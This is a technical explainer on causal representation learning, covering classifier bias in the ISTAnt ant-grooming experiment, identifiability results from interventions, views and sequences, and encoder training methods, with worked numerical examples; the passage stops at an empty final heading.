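Biologists often film an experiment because the outcome is a behaviour that somebody has to recognise. In *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when a network recognises the behaviour instead. Garden ants clean particles off one another, and the experiment tested whether the type of particle changes how much they do so. The researchers put one of two types of microparticle, chosen at random, on one ant in each group of three, and filmed how much the other two groomed it. They filmed five batches of nine groups and discarded one of the 45 videos because an ant's leg had stuck to the paint that marked it.

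The remaining 44 recordings form the ISTAnt dataset. Each lasts ten minutes, and the analysis used two frames a second, or 52,800 frames in all. Experts who didn't know the treatments labelled the grooming. For each frame, a frozen pretrained image network computed an embedding, and a small classifier trained on some of the labelled videos estimated the probability of grooming. Because the researchers assigned the particles at random, the treatment effect is simply the difference between the two groups' average grooming:

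effect = E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0],

where Y is grooming and T is the particle type. Cadei and colleagues compared the effect estimated from predictions with the effect estimated from the experts' labels. The frame is the unit for recognising grooming, but the group of ants is the unit for the experiment. There are 52,800 frames but only 44 independent chances to see what a particle does, and treating the frames as independent would make the result look far too certain.

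Random assignment does not protect the estimate from a biased classifier. The bias is

(mean prediction − mean truth, for T = 1) − (mean prediction − mean truth, for T = 0).

Errors cancel if they are equally large in both groups. Suppose there are 1,000 frames for each particle type, with grooming in 100 frames for type 1 and 60 for type 0. Every classifier in the table labels every grooming frame correctly but also labels some idle frames as grooming.

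| False alarms, type 1 and type 0 | Grooming frames counted | Estimated difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 100 and 60 | +40 | 100% |
| 0 and 50 | 100 and 110 | −10 | 97.5% |
| 25 and 25 | 125 and 85 | +40 | 97.5% |
| 100 and 100 | 200 and 160 | +40 | 90% |

A classifier with 97.5% accuracy reverses the effect, while one with 90% accuracy gets it exactly right.

### Encoders, labelled videos and thresholds

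Cadei and colleagues trained 6,480 classifiers to see which choices mattered. Even among those with balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on grooming and idle frames) above 95%, the estimated effect was off by up to 50% in either direction.

The encoder is one source of bias. If its embedding records the nest's background or position in the filming box, the classifier can use these as clues that may not hold in other videos. Of the six encoders, MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches, did clearly worst. Cadei and colleagues suspect that it attends too much to the background because the ants are so small. In support of this, its embeddings of labelled and unlabelled videos were much further apart when the two sets came from different positions (a distance of 761) than when the split was random (275). The other encoders differed in accuracy but had similar ranges of bias,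 so picking the most accurate one would not have solved the problem.

The choice of videos to label also affects the estimates. Labelling only one batch, or only the nests in one corner of the box, is convenient, but the classifier may then learn how grooming looks only there. If most of those ants received the same particle, it may also learn to associate their background with that particle's effect. Labelling randomly chosen videos gave estimates closer to the truth, especially when there were few labels, but it didn't remove the bias. The estimates from the 200 classifiers with the highest balanced accuracy were still off on average by more than chance would explain.

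Rounding a classifier's probabilities to yes or no causes bias even when the probabilities are perfect. Suppose 200 frames for one particle and 100 for the other are ambiguous, each with a 40% chance of showing grooming. Adding up the probabilities gives 80 and 40 grooming frames, a difference of 40. Rounding at the usual threshold of 0.5 gives 0 and 0, so the effect disappears. With a 60% chance, the true difference is 60, but rounding makes it 100. Rounding made the estimated effects significantly worse across all the classifiers. This mistake is easy to avoid because the classifier already outputs the probabilities.

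The researchers also compared ways to pick a classifier using a few labelled videos held back from training. In the most realistic setting, with few labels from selected batches, the most accurate classifier underestimated the effect by 18%. Choosing the one with the smallest treatment effect bias on the held-back videos reduced the underestimate to 11%.

Methods designed to recover causal variables were of little help. Some require intervening on the variable itself, but experimenters can't make an ant groom on command. Others require pairs of images known to show the same behaviour, which are hard to assemble without labels. Most of the methods also assume continuous variables, whereas grooming is binary.

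### Estimating the effect without labels

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024), a later paper by the group, tries to remove the bias during training. It treats each video as a separate experiment and penalises a classifier whose error varies between videos. This penalty discourages the classifier from relying on one nest's background, but the method still needs labels from the trial whose effect it estimates.

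Cadei, Demirel and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences*, set a harder task, which was to estimate the ISTAnt effect without using any of its labels. They filmed and labelled a similar experiment with other treatments, different lighting and a lower-quality recording set-up, then trained on that. They prove that the estimate is valid if the classifier is calibrated within each treatment and each combination of the other settings the analysis adjusts for:

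E[Y − g(X) | Z] = 0,

where g(X) is the prediction from the video and Z stands for the treatment and those settings. Overall calibration isn't enough, because too many false alarms for one particle can offset too few for the other.

To do this, they want a representation that contains no information about Z beyond what the grooming itself reveals, just as a biologist who labels videos shouldn't know which ants received which treatment. Their training method, DERM, weights each frame so that grooming becomes equally common in every setting. It also gives more weight to settings where grooming is harder to predict from the setting alone.

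For example, suppose two nest positions have equally many frames, and ants groom in 10% of frames at the first and 50% at the second. Grooming frames at the first position get a weight of about 2.65 and idle frames 0.29, while every frame at the second gets 1.47. Grooming frames then make up half the weight at each position, so recognising the position no longer helps the classifier predict grooming.

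According to the experts' labels, one particle led to about 20 seconds more grooming per video than the other. Ordinary training consistently underestimated this effect or missed it. Two methods that penalise differences between settings did better but sometimes failed. All three approaches sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong, but DERM never did. Its confidence intervals agreed reasonably well with the interval from the experts' labels for all five encoders tested.

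In simulations with coloured digits, DERM's reweighting reduced the average bias from 0.86 to 0.14 when the new experiment differed moderately from the old one. It helped less when some outcomes never occurred in some of the training settings, because weights could not balance them. The bias was then 0.75, compared with 1.05 for ordinary training. When the two experiments did not differ at all, DERM had a bias of 0.10 and ordinary training had none.

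Cadei and colleagues point out that checking calibration in the new experiment requires labelling some of it. A laboratory could label a few randomly chosen videos for each treatment and compare the classifier's errors between treatments. With so few videos, this check would catch a classifier that reverses the estimated effect more reliably than one that shifts it by a tenth. ("Scoring learned variables against known causes" covers T-MEX, a test that *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis* (2025) applies to 2,400 classifiers on the same ant videos.)

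## Checking whether the data can determine the variables

The ant researchers could train a classifier because experts had labelled the grooming. Without labels, an encoder has only the observations, and coordinates that mix the true variables together may fit them as well as the true variables do. If the data and the assumptions allow more than one set of variables, neither a bigger network nor more data of the same kind will identify the right one.

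### Many descriptions of the same data

An analyst with a table of people's heights and weights can replace each weight with the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. Tall and short people are equally likely to be at the 90th percentile, so the percentile is statistically independent of height. Height and percentile together determine the weight, so no information is lost. If the analyst is looking for two independent causes, they could report height and this percentile. They could also report body mass index and the weight percentile among people with the same index, which are independent of each other too.

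The mathematician Darmois published this construction in 1952, according to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023). It works from any starting coordinate. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) generalised it and showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted.

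Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that if the true variables z are independent and continuous, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z but is entangled with it, meaning that every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. A decoder that undoes f and then applies the true mixing function produces the same images from f(z) as the true mixing function produces from z. For example, if z consists of two independent standard normal variables, f can be a 45-degree rotation, because (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2 are also independent standard normal variables.

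They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

The theorem doesn't rule out methods that assume something about the mixing function, as additive decoders do. But such an assumption can be too strict. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that a mixing function that preserves all small distances and angles can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, so it can't be nonlinear.

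A model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters always give different distributions of observations. Hyvärinen and colleagues use a simulated coin as an example of a model that isn't identifiable. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is at least 0. Heads comes up 84% of the time whether μ and σ are both 1 or both 2. A million more tosses would give a more precise estimate of that percentage, but would not determine μ. The ratio μ/σ, however, is identifiable.

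Recovering the graph is a further problem, even when all the variables are recorded. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, gives the example of a linear chain X → Y → W with normally distributed noise. The same data also fit the reversed chain and a graph in which Y causes both X and W. Changing X changes W in the first graph but not in the other two.

### An intervention that excludes a rival

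Let Z₁ be a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

Z₂ = Z₁ + N,

where N is independent standard normal noise. Now define

U₁ = Z₁ and U₂ = Z₂ − Z₁.

U₂ is the noise N, so U₁ and U₂ are independent. An encoder that outputs them loses no information, since Z₂ = U₁ + U₂. Both descriptions fit the data perfectly, although the first has a cause and an effect and the second has two unrelated causes. Choosing the second is the same error as storing the noise in a collision instead of the speed of ball B.

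Suppose someone replaces Z₂ with a new standard normal value drawn independently of Z₁. In the first description, this is an intervention on one variable, and it leaves Z₁ and Z₂ uncorrelated. In the rival description, U₂ = Z₂ − Z₁ now has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and covariance −1 with U₁, so their correlation is −1/√2, or about −0.71. A clean intervention on U₂ would make it independent of U₁, so it could not produce this correlation. The new data therefore rule out the rival description.

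Other interventions would not have done so. If someone changes only the variance of Z₁, then U₁ changes, U₂ stays the same and the rival still fits. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, begin with an example of this kind. Making the noise N smaller while Z₂ keeps following Z₁ doesn't help either, because U₂ simply becomes less variable. What excluded the rival was a hard intervention on the effect, which cut Z₂ off from its cause. (Most of this literature calls such an intervention "perfect". The new value can still be random.)

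But a second rival survives even that. Let

V₁ = (2Z₂ − Z₁)/√5 and V₂ = (2Z₁ + Z₂)/√5.

In the original data, V₁ is standard normal and V₂ equals V₁ plus independent standard normal noise. After the intervention, V₁ and V₂ are uncorrelated standard normal variables. In both datasets, V₁ and V₂ have the same joint distribution as Z₁ and Z₂, although each of them combines Z₁ and Z₂.

To see why, compare how probable an observation x is in the two datasets. Its probability density depends on the density of the causal variables and on how much the mixing function stretches space at that point. The stretching is the same in both datasets, so it cancels from the ratio:

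log [p(x after) / p(x before)] = ½ Z₁ (Z₁ − 2Z₂).

An analyst can estimate the left side without knowing the mixing function. But the right side is a product, and the analyst cannot tell which factor is the cause. The candidates are Z₁ and Z₁ − 2Z₂, and the second is a multiple of V₁.

A third dataset, in which someone has raised the variance of Z₁ from 1 to 4, provides the missing information. The log ratio between this dataset and the original one is ⅜Z₁² − 0.69, which depends on Z₁ alone. If the analyst knows that the causes are linear and normally distributed, they can recover Z₁ from this ratio, up to scale and sign, and then recover Z₂ from the first ratio.

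### What counts as recovery

The names, order and units of learned variables are arbitrary, so the true variables can usually be recovered at best up to relabelling and rescaling. Each learned coordinate is then an invertible function of one true variable, such as the logarithm of a ball's mass. Relabelling and rescaling don't change the causal graph, and von Kügelgen and colleagues show that they don't change suitably defined strengths of causal influence either. But we can't tell from the learned coordinate whether one ball is twice as heavy as another, unless the assumptions limit the rescaling to multiplication by a constant.

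Recovery up to blocks is weaker because variables within a block may still be mixed. Additive decoders give this kind of recovery for objects. Recovery up to blocks is enough for an analyst who only wants to adjust for everything about a complaint except its tone.

In a third kind of result, the learned coordinate for a variable can also include some of its direct causes, called "surrounding parents". A surrounding parent of a variable is a direct cause of it that also directly affects everything the variable directly affects. In the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, Z₁ does not directly affect Z₃, so it is not a surrounding parent of Z₂, and the encoder has to separate Z₁ from Z₂. Z₃ affects nothing, so its only direct cause, Z₂, counts as a surrounding parent, and the coordinate for Z₃ might hold Z₃ + 5Z₂. Changing Z₂ while holding Z₃ fixed would then change this coordinate.

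Some data determine only which hidden variables affect which others, directly or indirectly. An analyst with such data still can't measure the variables themselves.

### One intervention per variable

Squires and colleagues assume that the causal relations and the mixing function are both linear. They prove that one hard intervention on each variable, plus a dataset without interventions, is enough to recover the graph and to recover the variables up to order and scale. In the worst case, recovery requires all of this data. It does not require paired observations or knowing which variable each intervention targets. With soft interventions, the data determine only which variables are upstream of which others.

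In one proposed application, the hidden variables describe the state of a cell, and each dataset comes from cells exposed to a different small molecule. The theorem then requires each molecule to disrupt a single mechanism completely, but many molecules are less selective. An engineer can partly check this assumption. Under the linear model, the engineer computes the inverse covariance matrix of the observations in each intervention dataset and subtracts the corresponding matrix for the dataset without interventions. If the intervention hit only one variable, the difference has rank 1 when that variable has no causes and at most rank 2 when it does. A rank above 2 means that the intervention hit more than one variable.

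In the worked example, raising the variance of Z₁ changes one entry of the inverse covariance matrix of the Zs, from 2 to 1.25, so the difference has rank 1. Replacing Z₂ gives a difference of rank 2. A linear mixing function doesn't change these ranks, so an analyst who sees only the observations can tell that Z₁ comes first.

Covariances alone cannot identify the causal model when there are more hidden variables than measured ones. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that one hard intervention per hidden variable is still enough to identify it if the noise is not normally distributed, because the data's higher-order cumulants then contain information that the covariances lack.

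Modeling images requires a nonlinear mixing function. In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) allow any smooth injective mixing function but keep the causal relations linear and the noise normal. Their proof uses the log ratio from the worked example, which is a quadratic function of the hidden variables however complicated the mixing function is. One hard intervention per variable is again enough to recover the variables up to order and scale. Soft interventions reveal only which variables are upstream of which, provided the interventions change more than the noise. Buchholz and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model is restrictive. It would be wrong even for the balls, since the speed of B after the collision depends on a product of mass and speed.

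Von Kügelgen and colleagues also drop the linearity assumption. They prove that for two variables, data without interventions plus one hard intervention on each variable are enough, if the original and altered mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other. For more variables, their guarantee requires two different hard interventions on each. With ten variables, it would therefore require 20 interventional datasets, and the analyst would also have to know that there are ten variables.

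These interventions are "unknown" in a limited sense, because results of this type require knowing which datasets share a target, as Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*. They prove that when each intervention targets one variable, this information amounts to knowing the targets themselves, apart from their names.

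### Matched pairs and several views

Comparing whole datasets wastes information if one can observe the same scene before and after an intervention. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) study such pairs in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*. In each pair, a random hard intervention acts on one variable or on none, with no record of which, and all the other noise terms stay the same.

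Choosing the description in which an intervention changes the fewest variables gives the wrong answer in the worked example. Let Z₁ = 1 and Z₂ = 1.5, so U₂ = 0.5. If someone raises Z₁ to 2, Z₂ rises to 2.5, so both Zs change. In the rival description, which uses the noise variables, U₁ changes but U₂ is still 0.5. Replacing Z₂ also changes only one noise variable, U₂. The noise description always needs just one change, because an intervention on a cause never spreads to the noise of its effects.

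Hard interventions exclude the rival because they give a variable a value unrelated to the old state of the scene. Across many pairs, the new values of Z₂ are independent of the old Z₁, whereas the new values of U₂ are correlated with it. Brehmer and colleagues prove the general case. The pairs for each target lie on their own surface in the space of all possible pairs, so any two models that fit the data must group the pairs by target in the same way. The independence of the new values then prevents the variables from mixing. The data therefore determine the graph, and the variables up to relabelling and rescaling, for any smooth mixing function.

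The theorem covers continuous variables and requires interventions on every one of them. It also requires the noise to stay the same before and after each intervention, which is harder to achieve. Two video frames taken just before and just after a hand moves something may come close to meeting this condition, but measurements of a patient taken before treatment and a month after it do not.

Several views of one scene can help determine the variables without any intervention. Suppose a camera and a microphone record the same collisions. The speeds and masses affect both recordings, the lighting affects only the image, and the echo of the room affects only the sound. We can train an encoder for each recording so that the two outputs agree for every collision. An output that depends on the lighting would break the agreement, because the lighting does not affect the sound. Two encoders that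 always output 0 would agree as well, so training must also reward them for keeping information.

The result is a block of everything the views share, in which speeds and masses may be mixed. A third recording that shares only the speeds with the others could split the block. But if every sensor responds to the same set of variables, adding more such sensors won't separate them.

### Sequences

A sequence of observations adds constraints because if two signals are independent, the value of one at any time is independent of the value of the other at every time. For example, two independent signals a and b might each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between successive values of a and 0.1 between successive values of b. The rotated signals (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are uncorrelated at any one moment. But the first now and the second a step later have a correlation of (0.9 − 0.1)/2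 = 0.4, so the rotated signals can't be independent.

If both correlations were 0.5, this would be 0 and the rotation would go undetected. Hyvärinen and colleagues consider it unrealistic to require every signal to have its own pattern over time, and they describe later results that instead require signals to be sufficiently non-normal and sufficiently dependent over time. Changes in a signal's variance between stretches of time can also make the signals identifiable, since each stretch adds constraints. But all these results apply to independent signals, and causal variables affect one another.

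*CITRIS* (2022) is a method for learning causal variables that change over time. It needs a sequence of observations, labeled at each step with the variables someone intervened on. It assumes that the state at each step depends only on the previous step, that the rules for this dependence stay the same, and that no variable affects another within a step. A variable may have several dimensions, such as a position in space, and the interventions may be soft.

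According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), the guarantee covers only the "minimal causal variables", meaning the parts that respond to interventions. If interventions only shift a ball left or right, the data may not determine whether its forward position belongs to the same variable. The survey also states that, for any two variables, someone must intervene on one but not the other at some steps. For example, the variables for a lamp and a fan on the same switch would stay entangled.

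*CITRIS* gets the graph wrong if effects happen faster than the frame rate. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), another survey, describes a successor, iCITRIS, that allows effects within a time step but requires hard interventions. A method may also fail on data that meets its assumptions in theory. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), CITRIS failed to recover the known causes in a simple optical experiment ("Scoring learned variables against known causes").

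Labels for the targets are hard to get when the variables are unknown. BISCUIT, which followed CITRIS in 2023, replaces them with a record of what an agent did, such as the movements of a robot arm. It assumes that each variable has two modes of behaviour, one when the agent interacts with it and one when the agent doesn't, and learns which actions switch each variable between modes. If no two variables follow the same pattern of interaction, and the two modes differ enough, the data determine each variable up to relabelling and rescaling. A robot that sometimes touches only the lamp and sometimes only the drawer provides such data without anyone writing down what it touched. The lamp and the fan on one switch still don't meet the first condition, because the robot always interacts with both at once.

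For events in continuous time, such as the firing of neurons, Ren, Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry* that observations taken at fixed intervals determine the hidden process only at the resolution of those intervals.

### Uncontrolled changes and yes-or-no variables

Hospitals, seasons and markets differ in many ways at once, and nobody arranges the differences one variable at a time. Ng and colleagues ask what can be recovered from such "general environments", in which the changes may be soft, may affect several variables together and have unknown targets. They allow any smooth invertible mixing function, but assume that each hidden variable is a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. (A second theorem lets the size of the noise depend on the causes.)

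Given its causes, the log density of a variable with such noise is a parabola, so its third derivative is 0. If the variable affects no others, the third derivative of the joint log density with respect to that variable is also 0, which helps to identify the last variable in the causal order. Repeating the argument on the remaining variables gives the whole graph. Each variable can be recovered up to mixing with its surrounding parents.

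The drawback is that the conditions of Ng and colleagues require at least eight environments for just two variables joined by an arrow, compared with three datasets under the linear theory. The environments must also differ in enough separate ways, so eight hospitals that differ only in their patients' average age would not meet the conditions.

Yes-or-no variables can be easier to determine. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues applies to continuous variables, which one can rotate and stretch in infinitely many ways. Three yes-or-no variables have eight joint states, which one can only shuffle. There are 40,320 ways to shuffle them, and something still has to exclude all but the 48 that just reorder the variables or swap "yes" and "no".

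The main restriction in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) is that each measurement depends on only a few hidden variables. In a mathematics test, for example, each question requires a few skills, a student has mastered each skill or not, and the pattern of correct answers shows which skills exist and who has them. Under further conditions, which fail only for exceptional parameter values, data collected without any intervention determine the variables up to relabelling.

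The arrows between skills are less certain. Zhang and colleagues describe the causal graph as identifiable, but their search can't distinguish between graphs that imply the same statistical independences. With two skills, any pattern of mastery fits "fractions help with algebra" and "algebra helps with fractions" equally well. The restriction on measurements is also unrealistic for raw pixels, since a lamp affects nearly all of them.

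### What stays the same

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* proposes a common explanation for these guarantees. In each case, the analyst knows that some property of part of the hidden state is the same across two or more observations or datasets. With several views, this property is the part's value. With an intervention on one variable, it is the distribution of the variables that the intervention does not affect. With sequences, it is the rule that takes the state from one step to the next. An encoder that keeps all the information and preserves this invariance recovers the invariant part as a block. The paper derives 30 published results in this way.

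The argument also requires that mixing in any other variable breaks the invariance. The worked example violates this condition. Replacing Z₂ leaves the distribution of Z₁ unchanged, so one could look for combinations aZ₁ + bZ₂ whose distribution also stays the same. Their variance is a² + 2ab + 2b² before the intervention and a² + b² after it. These are equal if b = 0, which gives Z₁, but also if b = −2a, which gives Z₁ − 2Z₂ and with it the second rival. If the new values of Z₂ also had a different mean, the mean of Z₁ − 2Z₂ would change too, and only multiples of Z₁ would keep the same distribution.

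The changes therefore needn't be interventions in the strict sense. In a simulation in the paper, methods designed for interventional data needed only the right distributions to stay the same. This makes it easier to find usable data for recovering the variables, but according to the paper, recovering the graph also requires causal assumptions. The analyst also has to know in advance which observations share an invariance, which may be the hardest thing to know in field data.

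*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers another unifying account, built on the log ratios that cancel the mixing function. It also covers prediction under unobserved conditions. Two models can agree on every dataset so far and disagree on the next one. For example, the model with the Zs and the model with the Vs agree until someone changes Z₁. Yi and colleagues work out when agreement on the observed conditions guarantees agreement on a new one. For someone who only wants to predict the effect of a new combination of drugs, that guarantee may matter more than recovering every variable.

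All these guarantees assume unlimited data and a model that fits perfectly, so they show what is possible, not how well a trained encoder will do. The table lists the main ones. The mixing function must be injective in every row except the first and last.

| Data available | Main further assumptions | What the data can determine |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated snapshots | None | No individual variables |
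| One hard intervention per variable, plus untouched data | Linear causal relations; linear mixing (Squires and colleagues) or normal noise (Buchholz and colleagues) | Variables up to order and scale; the graph |
| One soft intervention per variable, plus untouched data | The same, and the interventions change more than the noise | Which variables are upstream of which |
| Two different hard interventions per variable | Known number of variables (von Kügelgen and colleagues) | Variables up to relabelling and rescaling; the graph |
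| Pairs before and after a hard intervention | All other noise unchanged; every variable is sometimes the target (Brehmer and colleagues) | Variables up to relabelling and rescaling; the graph |
| Several views of each scene | The analyst knows which views share variables (*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*) | The shared variables, as a block |
| Sequences with known targets | No effects within a step; no two variables always targeted together (*CITRIS*) | The parts of the variables that respond to interventions |
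| Sequences with a record of an agent's actions | Two modes per variable; a different interaction pattern for each (BISCUIT) | Variables up to relabelling and rescaling |
| Many environments with unknown changes | Additive normal noise; sufficiently varied changes (Ng and colleagues) | The graph; variables up to mixing with surrounding parents |
| Snapshots governed by yes-or-no variables | Each measurement depends on few variables (Zhang and colleagues) | Variables up to relabelling; the graph up to some reversals |

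## Training an encoder from observations to variables

Even when the data determine the variables, training can produce an encoder that mixes them or drops one, because it lowers a loss in small steps on a finite dataset. Most methods use one of two kinds of loss. With a reconstruction loss, a decoder learns to rebuild the observation from the latent variables, and a constraint limits the form those variables can take. With a contrastive loss, the network learns to distinguish between kinds of observations, such as images from before and after an intervention, or matching and mismatched pairs.

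### Rebuilding the observation

The usual reconstruction model is the variational autoencoder. For an observation x, its encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent coordinate. The method draws z at random from this distribution, q(z | x), and the decoder turns z back into an observation. Training maximises the right-hand side of

log p(x | u) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z | u) ).

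The left side is the log probability of the observation under known conditions u, such as the environment it came from. Computing it requires averaging over every possible z, so training raises a lower bound instead. The first term on the right is higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. If the decoder models pixel noise as normally distributed with variance 1, this term is minus half the squared error summed over all pixels, plus a constant. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior p(z | u), the model's distribution over z given only those conditions.

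Causal assumptions usually enter through the prior. Suppose two independent variables both have variance 1 in one environment, and in a second environment the first has variance 4. An encoder that rotates them by 45 degrees fits the first environment just as well as one that keeps them separate. In the second environment, its coordinates have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. A prior with independent coordinates can't match that, so the rotating encoder gets a worse score.

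The KL term also puts a price on information. With a standard normal prior, a coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ costs

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A coordinate has collapsed when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image. It incurs no penalty but carries no information about the image. A coordinate that narrows a variable to a tenth of its natural spread (σ = 0.1) incurs an average penalty of about 2.3, so it is worth keeping only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that.

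An encoder trained under this rule tends to leave out small objects. Suppose a marble on a track covers 12 pixels of a 224 by 224 greyscale image and differs from the table by 0.5 in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. A decoder that leaves out the marble makes a squared error of 12 × 0.25 = 3, so recording the marble's position gains at most 1.5. If the lamp flickers and typically shifts all 50,176 pixels by 0.05, ignoring the flicker causes an error of about 125, and recording it gains about 63. The encoder will therefore record the flicker and leave out the marble, even if the engineer only cares where the marble goes. Assuming a pixel noise variance of 0.1 would multiply both gains by ten, which could be enough for the encoder to record the marble's position if it has a spare coordinate.

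### Telling observations apart

Buchholz and colleagues turned their theorem about hard interventions into a contrastive method. For each intervention i, a network receives a mixture of images from the intervention dataset and from the untouched one, and outputs a score g for each image. The probability it assigns to "intervention" is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and the loss is minus the log of the probability it assigns to the correct dataset. With equal numbers of images from both, the best possible score is

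g(x) = log [p(x after) / p(x before)],

which is the log ratio from which the mixing function cancels.

An ordinary classifier could learn this ratio without revealing any variables. Buchholz and colleagues therefore force the last layer to have the form that the ratio takes in a linear model with normal noise:

g(x) = α − β hₜ(x)² + γ hₜ(x) + (w · h(x))².

Here h is the encoder, hₜ is its coordinate for the intervention's target, and α, β, γ and the weights w are learned numbers. In the earlier example, Z₂ equals Z₁ plus noise until an intervention replaces it with an independent standard normal value. The log ratio is −½Z₂² + ½(Z₂ − Z₁)², so the network can match it with h = (Z₁, Z₂), β = ½ and w = (−1, 1)/√2. The weights then contain the causal equation, since Z₂ − Z₁ is the noise that the intervention removed. For an image with Z₁ = 1 and Z₂ = −1, the score is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, which gives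 an 82% probability of an intervention. Two penalties push the weights for all the interventions towards a graph with few arrows and no cycles.

On simulated images of five balls, whose coordinates affected one another, this method had a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.94. The MCC pairs each true variable with a different learned coordinate and averages the strengths of the correlations. A plain variational autoencoder, which didn't use the interventions, scored 0.31. But training with the contrastive loss can get stuck in one of many poor solutions, especially if the interventions don't shift the target's average. In one test with a linear mixing function, a neural encoder scored 0.05 and a linear encoder trained with the same loss scored 0.90, even though the data determined the variables in both cases.

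The other common contrastive loss uses matching pairs, such as two views of one scene. For an image with representation h, a match h⁺ and several mismatches h⁻, the InfoNCE loss is

−log [ exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(h, h⁻)/τ) ) ],

where s measures similarity and τ sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar pairs. With τ = 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 to the match and 0.1 to each of three mismatches, the match gets 62% of the total and the loss is 0.47. An encoder that gives every image the same representation gets 25% and a loss of 1.39, so total collapse doesn't pay.

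The encoder minimises this loss only when the similarity of two representations reflects how much more likely the two images are to be a match than a random pair. If images with closer true variables match more often, the encoder has to reproduce the distances between those variables. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) uses this kind of argument to prove that the encoder recovers the variables up to rotation if they lie on a sphere and meet certain statistical assumptions. A rotation can still mix the speeds of two balls, so separating the speeds requires a further constraint.

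An encoder trained on matching pairs tends to discard whatever differs within a pair. This helps if only the lighting differs. But many methods make the pairs by altering one image twice, and if the alterations include recolouring, the encoder learns to ignore colour, even when colour is one of the causal variables.

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when linear versions of reconstruction and joint-embedding training succeed. Joint-embedding training pulls the representations of matching views together. Both methods can discard irrelevant features if the alterations resemble those features closely enough. If they don't, more data won't help, whereas training with labels still succeeds given enough data. Joint embedding needs less resemblance than reconstruction when the irrelevant features are large, like the flickering lamp, and more when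 they are weak. The theorems cover only linear models, but two joint-embedding networks also held up considerably better than MAE in tests on severely corrupted images.

### The implicit latent causal model

Brehmer and colleagues built a complete reconstruction method for pairs of images taken before and after an unlabelled intervention. Their first version used the causal variables as its latent variables and included an explicit graph in its prior. It had to learn the graph and the variables together, and each is hard to learn without the other. On almost every dataset, at least one of three random seeds succeeded and at least one failed. Failed runs often got stuck on a model with roughly the right variables but an arrow pointing the wrong way, because any small change to the variables made the loss worse.

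The second version, the implicit latent causal model, has no explicit graph during training. Suppose again that Z₂ equals Z₁ plus noise. The first image shows Z₁ = 1 and Z₂ = 1.5, and then someone sets Z₂ to −1.

The encoder represents each image by its noise encodings, which are the noise values that would have produced the scene without an intervention. They are (1, 0.5) for the first image and (1, −2) for the second, since 1 + (−2) = −1. An intervention changes only one noise encoding, which was a problem in the theory but is useful here.

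It lets the model infer the target. The more a coordinate changes between the two images, the higher the probability that it was the target. For every other coordinate, the model replaces the two values with a shared average before decoding. If the model wrongly selects the first coordinate here, the decoder has to reconstruct both images with the same second coordinate, and the reconstruction error will be large.

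Next, the model turns the noise encodings into causal variables. As in the theorem, it can use the fact that the new value of Z₂ is independent of the old scene, while its new noise encoding averages −Z₁. For each coordinate, the model learns a "solution function" that shifts and rescales the encoding by amounts that a small network computes from the other encodings. Under the prior, the result is standard normal whatever the old scene was. To match the prior in this example, the function has to add the first encoding, which gives −2 + 1 = −1, the true new value of Z₂. (Flipping the sign would work too.) The same function gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for the first image. By making the new values independent of the old scene, the model has learned that Z₂ equals Z₁ plus noise.

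The loss is the variational bound for a pair of images. It penalizes poor reconstruction of either image and divergence of the encoder's distributions for the noise and the target from their priors. An extra term encourages the inferred targets to spread over all coordinates within a batch. Without it, the model might attribute every intervention to a few coordinates, and the rest might collapse.

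Training has four phases:

1. The encoder and decoder train briefly as a plain variational autoencoder.
2. The model starts to infer targets, but without solution functions.
3. The solution functions join in. For images, the encoder's early layers stay fixed from here on.
4. The model estimates a causal order and lets each solution function depend only on earlier variables.

Separating the second and third phases substantially improved the method's success, because randomly initialised solution functions would otherwise disturb the encoder. The other two phases helped only slightly.

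The last step is to find the causal graph, either by running a standard causal discovery algorithm on the learned variables and inferred targets, or by replacing one encoding with its median and checking which solution functions change their output. In the example, replacing the first encoding changes Z₂, but replacing the second doesn't change Z₁, so Z₁ comes first in the causal order. A similar test then separates direct causes from indirect ones.

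### How well it worked

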